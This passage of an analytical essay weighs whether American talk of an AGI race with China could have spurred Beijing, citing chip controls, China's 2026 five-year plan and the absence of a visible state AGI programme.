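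The last defence is that silence would not have slowed Beijing. On chips that is almost certainly true, since China's effort to make its own was eight years old when the 2022 controls arrived. On AGI the evidence fits neither side well. By the spring of 2026 Americans had been talking about a race for nearly a decade, and the USCC had openly called for a national project. Yet China's five-year plan that March said only that the government would "explore development paths" for general AI, and Transformer found no sign that the state was gathering the country's computing power for one big effort. The race that the commissioners had warned about, and that critics feared the talk would cause, had not yet appeared. Chinese leaders might, however, keep a national AGI programme secret, especially after prominent Americans had written that rivals would sabotage any national bid for superintelligence.
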